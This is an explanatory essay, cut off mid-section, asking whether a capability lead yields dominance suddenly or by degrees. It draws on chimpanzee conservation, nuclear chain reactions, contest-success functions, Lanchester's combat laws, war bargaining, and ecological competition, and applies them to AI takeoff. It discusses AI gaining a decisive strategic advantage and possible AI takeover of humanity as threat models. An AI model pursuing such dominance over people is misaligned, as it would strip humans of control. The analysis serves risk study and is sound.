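# Whether Greater Capability Leads to Dominance at a Threshold or by Degrees

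## The question and what would count as a threshold

An agent that is more capable than another usually does better when their interests conflict, but people disagree about how much better. The advantage may grow gradually as the gap in capability widens, or there may be a point past which the weaker side can no longer resist or compete at all. The question comes up in economics, ecology and arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Discussions often start with the relation between humans and chimpanzees.

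*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve 2023) gives average brain volumes of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living humans, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio is 3.7 for the *Homo sapiens* of the Pleistocene, whose brains were somewhat larger. This seems a small difference given how much power humans now have over chimpanzees. In the IUCN Red List entry *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee*, Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016) classed chimpanzees as Endangered. They suspected that numbers would fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050 through poaching, disease and the loss of forest to human activity. Humans also provide what protection chimpanzees have. Every country in their range forbids killing or capturing them, and close to a thousand confiscated chimpanzees live in sanctuaries. Chimpanzees have no say in either the threats or the protection.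 In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the same point about gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

One explanation is that our ancestors crossed a threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think they probably did. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's. It grew a little at a time, they write, and a giant gap still opened quickly by the standards of evolution. (Tattersall and colleagues would quarrel with "a little at a time": they find the growth extremely episodic and irregular, with a shrinkage at the end.)

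The other explanation is that outcomes change by degrees with the capability gap, and that many modest advantages add up over time to a large one. The economist Robin Hanson defended this kind of view about AI in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), go further and deny that intelligence is what made humans powerful. They point out that modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more knowledge and better tools.

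### Capability and dominance

Capability means how well an agent achieves goals across a stated range of tasks, not counting the resources and authority it holds. A capability gap is the difference between two agents on a stated measure of capability. Both definitions say "stated" because the comparison depends on which tasks are included. A chess program, for example, is far more capable than any person at chess but cannot argue with a landlord.

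Which range matters for dominance is debatable. The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* singles out real-world strategic action: predicting people, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years. An AI with these skills could pay someone to solve a Rubik's Cube if it couldn't solve one itself. One commenter objected that an agent on a laptop might have all these skills but achieve little because it had hardly any money. The author replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman until it had the resources to act. That usage is legitimate, but it comes close to making "the more capable agent wins" true by definition. If capability excludes resources, whether the more capable agent wins remains an open question.

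Dominance is a lasting state in which one agent decides what another gets and the other cannot reverse it. Winning one contest is not enough, since a beaten chess player can play again. Nor is being richer, since a wealthy household does not decide what its neighbours eat. The power to destroy is not enough either. Two states with nuclear weapons can each ruin the other while neither dictates to the other, and the Ebola virus has killed huge numbers of apes in Gabon and Congo without controlling how the survivors live. Writers on AI also speak of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination if it chooses. An agent with such a lead does not dominate until it uses it.

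Humans and chimpanzees fit the definition, though imperfectly, because humans are not a single agent. Poachers and legislators want opposite things, and Humle and colleagues rank poaching as the greatest threat to most chimpanzees even though it is illegal everywhere chimpanzees live. Humans still count as dominant because chimpanzees can't overturn the result, whichever group of humans prevails.

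### From resources to lasting dominance

An agent's resources can lead to dominance over another agent in three steps. The resources produce capability, as when more computing power makes a better AI model. That capability lets the agent win contests, and those victories may or may not lead to lasting dominance. There may be a threshold at any of these steps, and a threshold at one does not imply a threshold at the others.

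Suppose a sprinter improves by a hundredth of a second a month, and speed alone decides races. Her improvement is gradual, but she goes from losing to winning on the day she becomes faster than her rival. This sudden change doesn't make the sprinter dominant, because her rival can train over the winter and take the gold medal back.

A sharp rise in the first link can also produce little or no change in the second. Chess programs already beat every human, so doubling a program's strength overnight would not change its results against human players. Narayanan and Kapoor predict similar ceilings elsewhere. They think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election and that trained people are already near that limit, in which case even a very large capability gap would add little accuracy. This is a prediction, and other people expect much more from AI forecasters.

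The reverse can also happen. Greater capability might improve results in each contest by small degrees, while the winner puts its gains into the next contest, so that a threshold appears only in the last link.

Much of the dispute about AI is over which link to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can keep control of the step from capability to power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, believers in superintelligence have given up on controlling that step and rely instead on giving powerful systems the right goals. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* puts "a long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society. Two people can therefore expect the same progress in AI capability and still disagree about who will end up in control.

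### Breaks, steep slopes and changes of regime

People use "tipping point" to mean several different things. In a break, the outcome jumps, and no adjustment of the cause, however fine, produces the values in between. In a steep but smooth change, the outcome passes quickly through all the values in between. In a change of regime, the system starts to behave differently, which can happen without any quantity jumping at that moment. A *threshold effect* occurs when a small change in the underlying quantity, near some value, produces a change of regime or a very large change in outcome; a steep slope alone is not enough.

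Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with the nuclear chain reaction. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) defines the effective multiplication factor, *k*, as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. The neutron population shrinks from one generation to the next if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one.

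With a steady outside source of neutrons, each batch leaves *k* times as many descendants in the next generation and *k*² in the one after. The total therefore settles at the source multiplied by 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below one. In the worked example in the Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons per second sustains a level of 2,500 at *k* = 0.6 and 71,400 at *k* = 0.986. The rise is steep but smooth, and at *k* = 0.9994 the multiplier would be about 1,667. At *k* = 1 the sum no longer has a limit and the population never settles, even though *k* itself passes smoothly through one.

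Enrico Fermi's team took a real pile through this point in Chicago in 1942. As Yudkowsky (2008) tells the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, the team drew out the last control rod in stages. At first the radiation rose and levelled off each time, as Fermi had predicted. Then he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing. It did, with *k* at 1.0006. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the book's supplement, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. The same page puts the explosion point for such a reaction only 0.65 percent further on.

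The effect of crossing the threshold takes time to become visible. After one generation, a pile at 1.0006 and a pile at 0.9994 differ by about a tenth of one percent. The pile at 1.0006 needs some 1,155 generations to double, and at Chicago's pace each generation takes roughly a tenth of a second. Someone watching for one second would notice nothing special. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the Earth system, accordingly includes time in its definition, under which a tiny further push past the critical value changes the state by at least a set amount *within a stated observation time*. Anyone who asks whether a small lead in capability is decisive also has to specify the period.

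Fermi could stop his reaction by pushing the rods back in, but other changes of regime are harder to undo. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes shallow lakes in which water plants keep the water clear, and clear water helps the plants grow. As nutrients wash in from farmland, little seems to happen until the lake abruptly turns murky and the plants largely disappear. The plants return only after nutrients fall well below the level at which the collapse occurred. Deeper lakes may respond to the same pollution gradually.

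In their minimal model, the murkiness *x* changes at the rate *a* − *bx* + *r f*(*x*), where *a* is the inflow of nutrients, *b* the rate at which the lake sheds them, and *r f*(*x*) the recycling of nutrients already in the water. The lake can have two stable states only if the recycling term's steepest slope exceeds *b*. As with the uranium, a threshold becomes possible when self-reinforcement outpaces loss. Since dominance is by definition irreversible by the weaker side, the lake is arguably the better analogy for it.

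Neither case is evidence that capability works this way. Yudkowsky called the analogy with self-improving AI inexact, because neutrons repeat the same step while each new discovery differs from the last. A reader commented on the post that Yudkowsky had given no model to quantify the prediction, so the story argued only that it was plausible. That seems right. The chain reaction shows that a smooth change in a cause can have a drastic effect, but it doesn't show whether capability has a critical value.

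### How the choice of axis changes the picture

The same history can look sudden or gradual depending on which measure one plots. The table shows an invented AI system whose strength doubles every year, while ten rivals stay at fixed strengths between 40 and 60. Its benchmark scores follow the S-shaped curve that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits to real models. The score depends on capability minus the difficulty of the test, and equals 50% when the two match. In this example, capability is the number of doublings and the difficulty is 4.

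| Year | Strength | Logarithm (doublings) | Benchmark score | Rank among eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 11th |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 12% | 11th |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 50% | 11th |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 73% | 11th |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 88% | 1st |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 98% | 1st |

Strength grows exponentially, its logarithm rises steadily, the score rises fastest in the middle years, and the rank goes from last to first in one year, though nothing unusual happens to the system at any point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes the same ambiguity in Elo ratings, the chess-style scores in which the difference between two players predicts the share of points each will win. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in strength. A dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly in larger AI models,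 was largely about this kind of measurement effect. *CurveShift* (2026) cites it as a case of an apparent jump that came from the metric.

Perrier (2025) explains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that an ordinal scale, which records only who is ahead of whom, stays equally valid under any transformation that keeps the order. An interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, stays valid only under linear transformations. So if we know only that humans are more capable than chimpanzees, it is meaningless to say that the gap is small or that outcomes rose steeply across it.

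How steep a curve looks, then, depends partly on the scales chosen for its axes. Breaks and changes of regime are more robust, because stretching an axis continuously can't remove them. In the reactor example, the multiplier 1/(1 − *k*) rises ever more steeply as *k* approaches one, while its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, falls to zero in a straight line. The threshold is at *k* = 1 on both graphs. Measuring by rank can turn smooth progress into a break, but rank is what matters when the whole prize goes to whoever comes first.

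### Why the answer matters for AI

The answer affects how much warning people would get and how dangerous a small lead is. If dominance comes by degrees, trouble should show while it is still minor, and a company a few months behind the leader is only slightly worse off. If there is a threshold, trouble may not show until it is serious, and that company may be much worse off. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA warns that a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capability, might leave only one chance to get things right. Ord expects AI that speeds up AI research to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares see possible thresholds as a reason to act soon, but their main conclusion, that everyone dies if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, does not depend on them. It requires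 only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly.

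## Mathematical models of a single contest

Chess federations use a formula to predict results from the gap in playing strength between two players. Economists, military theorists and political scientists have written similar formulas for lobbying, lawsuits, battles and wars. All of them describe the second link, from capability to winning. In most of them, the chance of winning changes smoothly with strength, though sometimes very fast. Jumps mostly appear when a side can choose how hard to compete, or whether to compete at all.

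### From a gap in strength to a chance of winning

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the rating system that the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. In the version now in common use, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two expected scores by ten, so at 800 points the weaker player still expects about one point in a hundred games. There is no gap at which the chance disappears.

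An Elo rating summarises past results, so it can't show how much work or money a player would need to gain 100 points. Contest success functions start from the effort instead. The best known comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study groups that spend money competing for a government privilege. If the two sides put in efforts *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability

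*x*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

With *m* = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. A side with 20% more effort than its opponent wins 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, of the time. With a higher *m*, the same lead gives that side a greater chance of winning.

| Exponent *m* | Chance of winning with a 20% lead | Lead needed for a 95% chance | Elo gap that matches a 20% lead |
|---|---|---|---|
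| 1 | 55% | 19 times the effort | 32 points |
| 5 | 71% | 1.8 times | 158 points |
| 20 | 97% | 1.16 times | 633 points |

All three curves are smooth. When the two sides are nearly equal, each extra 1% of effort adds roughly *m*/4 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is a quarter of a point when *m* is 1 and five points when it is 20. The curve becomes a sudden jump only as *m* goes to infinity, when the side with slightly more effort is certain to win.

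In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret the exponent as a measure of luck. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the less the shocks vary, the higher *m* is. When *m* is close to zero, effort hardly affects who wins. In one model they describe, by the economists Baye and Hoppe, the exponent follows from how the contest works. Firms run experiments, and the firm with the best design gets the patent. If one firm runs twelve experiments and its rival runs ten, each of the twenty-two is equally likely to produce the best design, so the first firm has a 12 in 22 chance of winning, which matches Tullock's formula with *m* = 1.

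Elo's formula is also Tullock's on a logarithmic scale, which turns the ratio of strengths into a difference between ratings. If a player's strength is 10^(rating/400) and *m* is 1, the two formulas give the same number.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that in some contests the difference in effort itself is what counts, with no logarithm involved. His formula is

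1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *y*)))

where *k* sets the sharpness, as *m* does in Tullock's. With *k* = 0.04, a side with 120 units against 100 wins 69% of the time, and so does a side with 1,020 against 1,000. Tullock's formula with *m* = 1 gives 55% in the first case and 50.5% in the second. At 1,200 against 1,000 the ratio is back to 1.2 and Tullock's figure is 55% again, but Hirshleifer's is now 99.97%. If differences decide a contest, then two rivals who both grow tenfold will see a modest lead become overwhelming although neither has gained on the other in percentage terms.

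The two formulas also differ in what happens to a side that puts in nothing. Under Tullock's, it loses everything to any opponent who puts in something. Under Hirshleifer's, with *k* = 0.04 and an opponent who puts in 100, it keeps 1.8%. Hirshleifer thought Tullock's ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. He preferred his own difference form where the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the victors get tired.

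The result of either formula can be read as a chance of winning the whole prize or as a share of it. *Colonel Blotto* games, in which two commanders spread their forces over several battlefields, can use either reading. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a version that divides the value of each battlefield from a lottery version in which one side takes all of it, and suggests the lottery for things like radio jamming. The choice matters a good deal for dominance, because the weaker side still gets nearly half the prize if 55% is the stronger side's share, but one side gets nothing if 55% is its chance of winning.

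### Lanchester's laws of combat

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two laws for how fast opposing armies destroy each other. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) gives these laws as equations for the rate at which each army shrinks.

Suppose that armies of size *x* and *y* shoot at each other with aimed fire. Each soldier on the first side disables *a* enemies a minute, and each soldier on the second disables *b*. Then

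d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

Dividing one equation by the other gives *ax* d*x* = *by* d*y*, and integrating shows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant through the battle, which is the square law. With equal weapons, an army of 1,200 that disables every soldier in an army of 1,000 has √(1,200² − 1,000²), or about 663, soldiers left, so it has lost about 537.

Now suppose that the soldiers fire blindly into the area the enemy occupies. A bigger army has more guns but also gives the other side more to hit, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

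d*x*/d*t* = −*bxy* and d*y*/d*t* = −*axy*

Dividing gives d*x*/d*y* = *b*/*a*, so *ax* − *by* stays constant, which is the linear law. The army of 1,200 now finishes with only 200 soldiers, and each side has lost 1,000. A line of spearmen fighting one against one follows the same law, because the extra soldiers on the larger side have to wait their turn.

The square law assumes that every soldier can reach every enemy and moves on to a new target after each kill. Real armies rarely manage this with all their troops at once. Some military analysts use a compromise exponent of 1.5, which would leave about 460 survivors.

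An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers twice as effective to hold its own under the linear law, and four times as effective under the square law. Under the square law, a group of less capable fighters can therefore make up for a large gap in ability if it has enough people and they fight together. If the army of 1,200 arrives in two halves, one after the other, the army of 1,000 beats both and still has 529 soldiers. Under the linear law, splitting the army would make no difference.

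Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's model is the extreme case of Tullock's formula, in which *m* is infinite and the larger of two equally effective armies always wins. The winner changes abruptly at parity, but the number of survivors rises continuously from zero. The rise is very steep under the square law, where a 1% lead leaves the winner with 14% of its army and a 20% lead leaves it with 55%. The result is certain because the model leaves out chance. If casualties fall at random, the smaller army sometimes wins, and the probability of winning rises gradually with relative size instead of jumping at parity. The larger the armies, the steeper this rise.

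### Repetition and ruin

A player with a 100-point Elo advantage wins about 64% of games, if there are no draws. Because luck averages out over more games, the same player wins a nine-game match 81% of the time and a 101-game match more than 99% of the time. A player who wins only 55% of games needs a match of about 400 games to have a 98% chance of winning it, and one who wins 51% needs about 10,000.

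Repeating a contest has much the same effect as raising the exponent. When the players are nearly equal, a match of 101 games, each with *m* = 1, behaves like a single contest with *m* of about 8. A court case, an election or a war contains many smaller contests, so its sharpness may depend largely on their number and independence. The averaging fails if luck such as the weather affects all the games at once, or if the weaker player learns from losing.

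In a match the winner only has to be ahead at the end. The gambler's ruin, a problem that Pascal and Fermat discussed in the 1650s, continues until one player has nothing. Each player starts with *N* units and the loser of each round hands one to the winner. Let *p* be the stronger player's chance in each round and *q* = 1 − *p* the weaker player's. Any sequence of rounds that ends with the stronger player taking everything has *N* more wins than losses. Swapping its wins and losses gives a sequence that ends in that player's ruin and is less likely by a factor of (*p*/*q*)ᴺ. The overall odds are therefore (*p*/*q*)ᴺ to one, and the stronger player's chance is

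*p*ᴺ/(*p*ᴺ + *q*ᴺ)

The probability of winning everything again follows Tullock's formula, with the number of units each player starts with as the exponent. A player who wins 55% of rounds takes everything 88% of the time when each side starts with 10 units, and 99.996% of the time when each starts with 50. The larger game lasts around 500 rounds, and for much of that time an observer might think the players were well matched.

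A small edge in skill can also outweigh a large deficit in resources. In a fair game, a player with 10 units against an opponent with 50 wins everything one time in six. If the poorer player wins 55% of rounds, that rises to 87%. But a very poor player may not last long enough to benefit. A player who starts with a single unit goes broke 82% of the time, even with the same 55% chance of winning each round.

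Ruining an opponent looks more like dominance than winning a match does, but only because the rules end the game at zero, so the loser can't come back. In practice, a bankrupt firm can find new investors, and a defeated country usually still has its people. The rules also prevent the weaker player from quitting while they still have something left.

### When a side can choose whether to fight

Contestants who pay for their own effort may change their behaviour abruptly even when the odds change smoothly. For example, in Hirshleifer's formula with *k* = 0.04, a player might value the prize at 200 and pay 1 for each unit of effort. If the opponent puts in 125 units, the player's best reply is 169, which wins 85% of the time. If the opponent puts in 126, the best reply is nothing, which wins less than 1% of the time. The player's expected profit is tiny in both cases, so the player hardly minds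 which happens, but the likely winner changes.

Hirshleifer gives an example in which one side submits from the start. One player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first puts in about 66 units of effort, the second puts in none, and they end up with 93% and 7%. He also found that two equal sides can leave each other alone if differences in effort affect the outcome weakly enough. With a prize of 100, neither has a reason to arm as long as *k* is no more than 0.04. Above that, each side would gain more from its first unit of effort than it gives up, so mutual disarmament is no longer stable. Under Tullock's formula, neither submission nor mutual disarmament is ever stable, because the smallest effort wins everything against an opponent who makes none.

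These examples leave out bargaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and they could settle instead. Both sides should prefer to fighting a settlement that gives them the likely result of a war without the destruction.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth *V* = 100. Fighting costs each side *c* = 20, the winner takes everything, and in peacetime each side has 50. If the stronger side would win with probability *p*, it expects *pV* − *c* from fighting. It does better by attacking when 100*p* − 20 is more than 50, or *p* is above 0.7. At *p* = 0.69 it expects 49 from fighting and keeps the peace, while at 0.71 it expects 51 and attacks. The attack raises its expected payoff by one unit and lowers the weaker side's from 50 to 9.

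This is a threshold effect in the full sense. The lead in strength needed to reach the threshold depends on how sharp the contest is. Under Tullock's formula, a side needs 2.3 times its rival's strength to reach *p* = 0.7 if *m* is 1, an 18% lead if *m* is 5, and a 4% lead if *m* is 20.

The threshold also depends on the cost of fighting and the value of peace. If war cost the stronger side only 5, it would attack at *p* = 0.55. If war cost 50 or more, as it presumably would between two states with nuclear weapons, the stronger side would gain nothing by attacking, even if it were certain to win. If it also earned 40 from trade that a war would end, peace would be worth 90 to it, more than the 80 it would get from certain victory. If it then learned to make most of those goods itself, so that the trade was worth only 15, it would expect 70 from war and 65 from peace at *p* = 0.9. It would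 then attack, even though it had not become any better at fighting.

The weaker side can prevent the attack by giving up more. At *p* = 0.75 the stronger side expects 55 from war, so a new division of 55 to 45 satisfies it. The weaker side gives up 5 and keeps 45, whereas it would expect only 5 from war. Above 0.7, it gives up one more unit for each percentage point increase in the stronger side's odds, so the settlement changes gradually with the odds and the threshold disappears. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that this holds more generally. In its model, one side makes an offer, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize. If both sides know the odds, the side making the offer always does better by conceding than by fighting, by exactly *d*, no matter how much it has to concede.

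In the example, even a side that is certain to lose keeps 20, because the stronger side would lose that much by fighting for it. But a more capable side may also lose less when it fights. Under Lanchester's square law, an army of 1,200 loses 45% of its soldiers in destroying an army of 1,000, while an army of 3,000 loses 6%. As the stronger side's expected losses fall toward zero, so does the share the weaker side can keep. The stronger side could come to control nearly everything through a series of small concessions, without a war or any threshold.

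Fearon gives two main reasons why concessions may fail. One is private information. A weaker side that thinks *p* is 0.75 will offer 55, which isn't enough if *p* is really 0.85. The stronger side can't credibly announce the true figure, since it would gain by exaggerating. Powell doubts that this explains long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of what the other can do. The explanation also doesn't fit the start of the Second World War very well, since Britain became readier to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

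The other reason is that a side may be unable to keep a promise once its power changes. Suppose a dispute covers two years, with 100 at stake in each, and a war in the first year would settle both. The side that is stronger now would win that war with probability 0.8 and would lose 20 from the fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to it. Its rival is growing fast, and by next year the probability will drop to 0.2. The rival can hand over at most the whole 100 this year. Next year it will offer only what the declining side could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining side, less than the 140 it expects from war, so it attacks in the first year.

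Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 150 over the two years and left the rival 50, since the rival expects only 20 from a war. But the second year's payment would depend on the goodwill of a rival that no longer had to make it. If the declining side's probability of winning fell only to 0.7, it could still demand 50 next year, and a peace worth up to 150 would be possible. In this example, the declining side does better by fighting now only if the probability will fall below 0.6. Fearon stresses that the rival's growth doesn't cause the war by itself, since a rising state has good reason to offer concessions to prevent an attack. War occurs because the rising state can't commit to honoring the deal once it is stronger. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where conceding land strengthens the other side in later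 disputes.

So a rapid change in capability can be more dangerous than a large but stable gap, and the attack may come from the side that is about to fall behind. Powell adds that a state may attack even without a shift in power, because keeping up its defences forever would cost more than trying once to remove the threat.

### Attempts to estimate the formulas

The ruin game and the patent contest show where an exponent could come from. For most real conflicts, though, people assume a value of *m*, and therefore assume how decisive a small lead is. Some researchers have tried to estimate *m* from data.

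Hwang constructed a family of formulas with Tullock's and Hirshleifer's as limiting cases, and fitted it to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. His data gave the number of soldiers on each side for the earlier battles and a ratio of "combat power" for the later ones. An estimate of *m* only makes sense relative to the measure used, because replacing the number of soldiers with its square would halve the exponent estimated from the same battles. The problem is worse for capability, because *m* has no definite value if we know only which agent is more capable.

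Counting soldiers also leaves out how well they fight. Hwang recounts that the retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy compared 81 engagements between German and Allied forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. Hwang also discusses a 2004 book in which Stephen Biddle argued that how an army uses its forces can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. A model based only on troop numbers would treat these differences as luck, making the outcome appear to depend less on capability than it does.

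Others have fitted Lanchester's equations to single battles. Das (2019), in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, fitted them to the Battle of Kursk in 1943, using both least squares and maximum likelihood. Such a fit can describe how the two sides wore each other down, but it can't show that the same coefficients would hold in another battle. A single battle also isn't enough to estimate how often the weaker side would have won.

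Jia and colleagues also note that researchers can't observe effort directly, so they substitute casualties, troop numbers or money, and they have no good way to add in morale or intelligence. Effort also changes with the score. When Jia used basketball games to compare the formulas, he dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also dropped games after March 31, when some teams already know their final standing and may stop trying. Wars have the same problem, but researchers can't remove the affected cases as easily. The start of a war is even harder to predict than its result. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. We shouldn't expect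 wars to begin exactly at a calculated switching point.

Even good data may not show which formula is right. Jia and colleagues report that one comparison favoured a formula based on the normal distribution over the logistic curve that Hirshleifer used, while another favoured the logistic curve in all six of its data sets. A later survey concluded that telling the formulas apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

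The choice of formula hardly matters for close contests. Elo assumed normally distributed performances, and at a gap of 200 points both that assumption and the logistic formula give the stronger player 76%. At 1,200 points, the logistic formula gives the weaker player one point in a thousand games, while the normal distribution gives one in about 90,000. The formulas therefore disagree most about very unequal opponents, where the question of dominance arises. Testing which is more accurate there would take thousands of games between players that far apart. Few people would play that many, but computer programs can do it overnight.

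## Models in which an early lead grows or fades

The formulas for a single contest take each side's strength as given. Over the years, however, strength changes, and a small lead can grow, fade or stay the same. Ecologists have modelled this for about a century, and economists and AI researchers have recently begun to do so. In most of these models, a lead grows if the forces that reinforce it are stronger than the forces that erode it. The threshold is the point where the two are equal, and the size of the initial lead often matters less than one might expect.

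### Two populations that share a resource

A population living alone grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, the number its environment can support. Between the world wars, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended this idea to two populations that need some of the same things. If the populations have *N*₁ and *N*₂ members and carrying capacities *K*₁ and *K*₂, then

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *aN*₂)/*K*₁)

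d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *aN*₁)/*K*₂)

Here *r* is how fast a population grows when resources are plentiful, and *a* is how much the two populations' resource use overlaps. With *a* = 0.8, ten members of one population use as much of the other's resources as eight of the other's own members would.

The populations settle at the sizes where both growth rates are zero. For the second population, that size is (*K*₂ − *aK*₁)/(1 − *a*²), as long as that figure is positive. The table shows the results for an overlap of 0.8 as the first population's capacity rises and the second's stays at 1,000.

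| Capacity of the first | Members of the first | Members of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 556 | 556 |
| 1,100 | 833 | 333 |
| 1,200 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 1,240 | 1,222 | 22 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 |

The second population shrinks linearly as its disadvantage grows. It is 40% smaller at a 10% disadvantage, 96% smaller at 24%, and extinct at 25%, when *K*₁ reaches 1,250. When only a few of its members remain, the first population is at its full capacity, and the survivors can multiply only if *K*₂ is greater than *aK*₁. They would recover if *K*₁ were below 1,250 but dwindle if it were above. Decline can therefore be gradual even though elimination has a threshold. A real population of 22, the number left at a 24% disadvantage, might also die out in one bad winter before *K*₁ reached 1,250.

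If the overlap is complete (*a* = 1), the population with the higher capacity always eliminates the other, however small its lead. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Exclusion can take a long time. With a 1% lead and *r* = 0.5 per year, the weaker population halves only about every 140 years once it is rare.

An overlap above 1 means that each population harms the other more than itself, perhaps by fighting. If *a* is 1.2 and the populations are otherwise identical, whichever starts out larger wins. A population of 1,000 that already holds the territory can also keep out a small group of newcomers with a capacity of up to 1,200, so an early start can outweigh greater capability.

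The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested these ideas in the 1930s on single-celled *Paramecium*. When two species ate the same bacteria in the same tubes, one died out. When he paired the species that died out with a third that fed nearer the bottom, both survived. Researchers have since applied similar equations to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. If such equations hold for competing agents in general, the outcome depends on how much the agents need the same things, as well as on how large the capability gap is.

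### AI that improves AI

The carrying capacities in these equations stay fixed, so winning doesn't make a population more capable. AI might be different, because a better AI system could help build its successor.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals depends largely on how its head start compares with the speed of progress. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, a project that was months ahead would finish before its nearest rival began. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it together. Suppose the leader is always six months ahead. Its system is 1.4 times as strong as the runner-up's if the strength of AI systems doubles every year, and 64 times as strong if it doubles every month.

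Bostrom thought that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, since each improvement would add to the effort behind the next. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research.

Let *R* be the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the cumulative research on it. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per year. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1 − *R*) times as long as the one before, which is 15% longer if *R* is 0.8 and 13% shorter if *R* is 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes three and a half years with *R* = 0.8 and about three and a half months with *R* = 1.2. With *R* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 7.7 years, so some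 physical limit would have to end the process.

The critical value, *R* = 1, also determines what happens to a lead. When two developers follow the same path and one is always six months ahead, the ratio between their systems shrinks toward one if *R* is below 1, stays constant if *R* is exactly 1, and grows without limit if *R* is above 1.

Research also needs computer chips for experiments, and better software doesn't supply more of them. If a chip shortage meant that doubling software quality raised research output by only 41%, *R* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. *R* is hard to estimate from the history of AI because research staff and computing budgets grew as the software improved.

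### RAND's model of economic advantage

A lead might also become decisive without any such explosion. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for the research institute RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma describes a regime in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them. The technology gap *x* compares how good the two blocs' AI is, and the deployment gap *z* compares how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap *h* covers chips, data centres and energy, and the capital gap *k* covers other productive equipment. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

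The leader begins with a temporary head start. In slightly simplified notation, once that has faded and while hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps follow

d*x*/d*t* = *βz* − *ux*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *vz*

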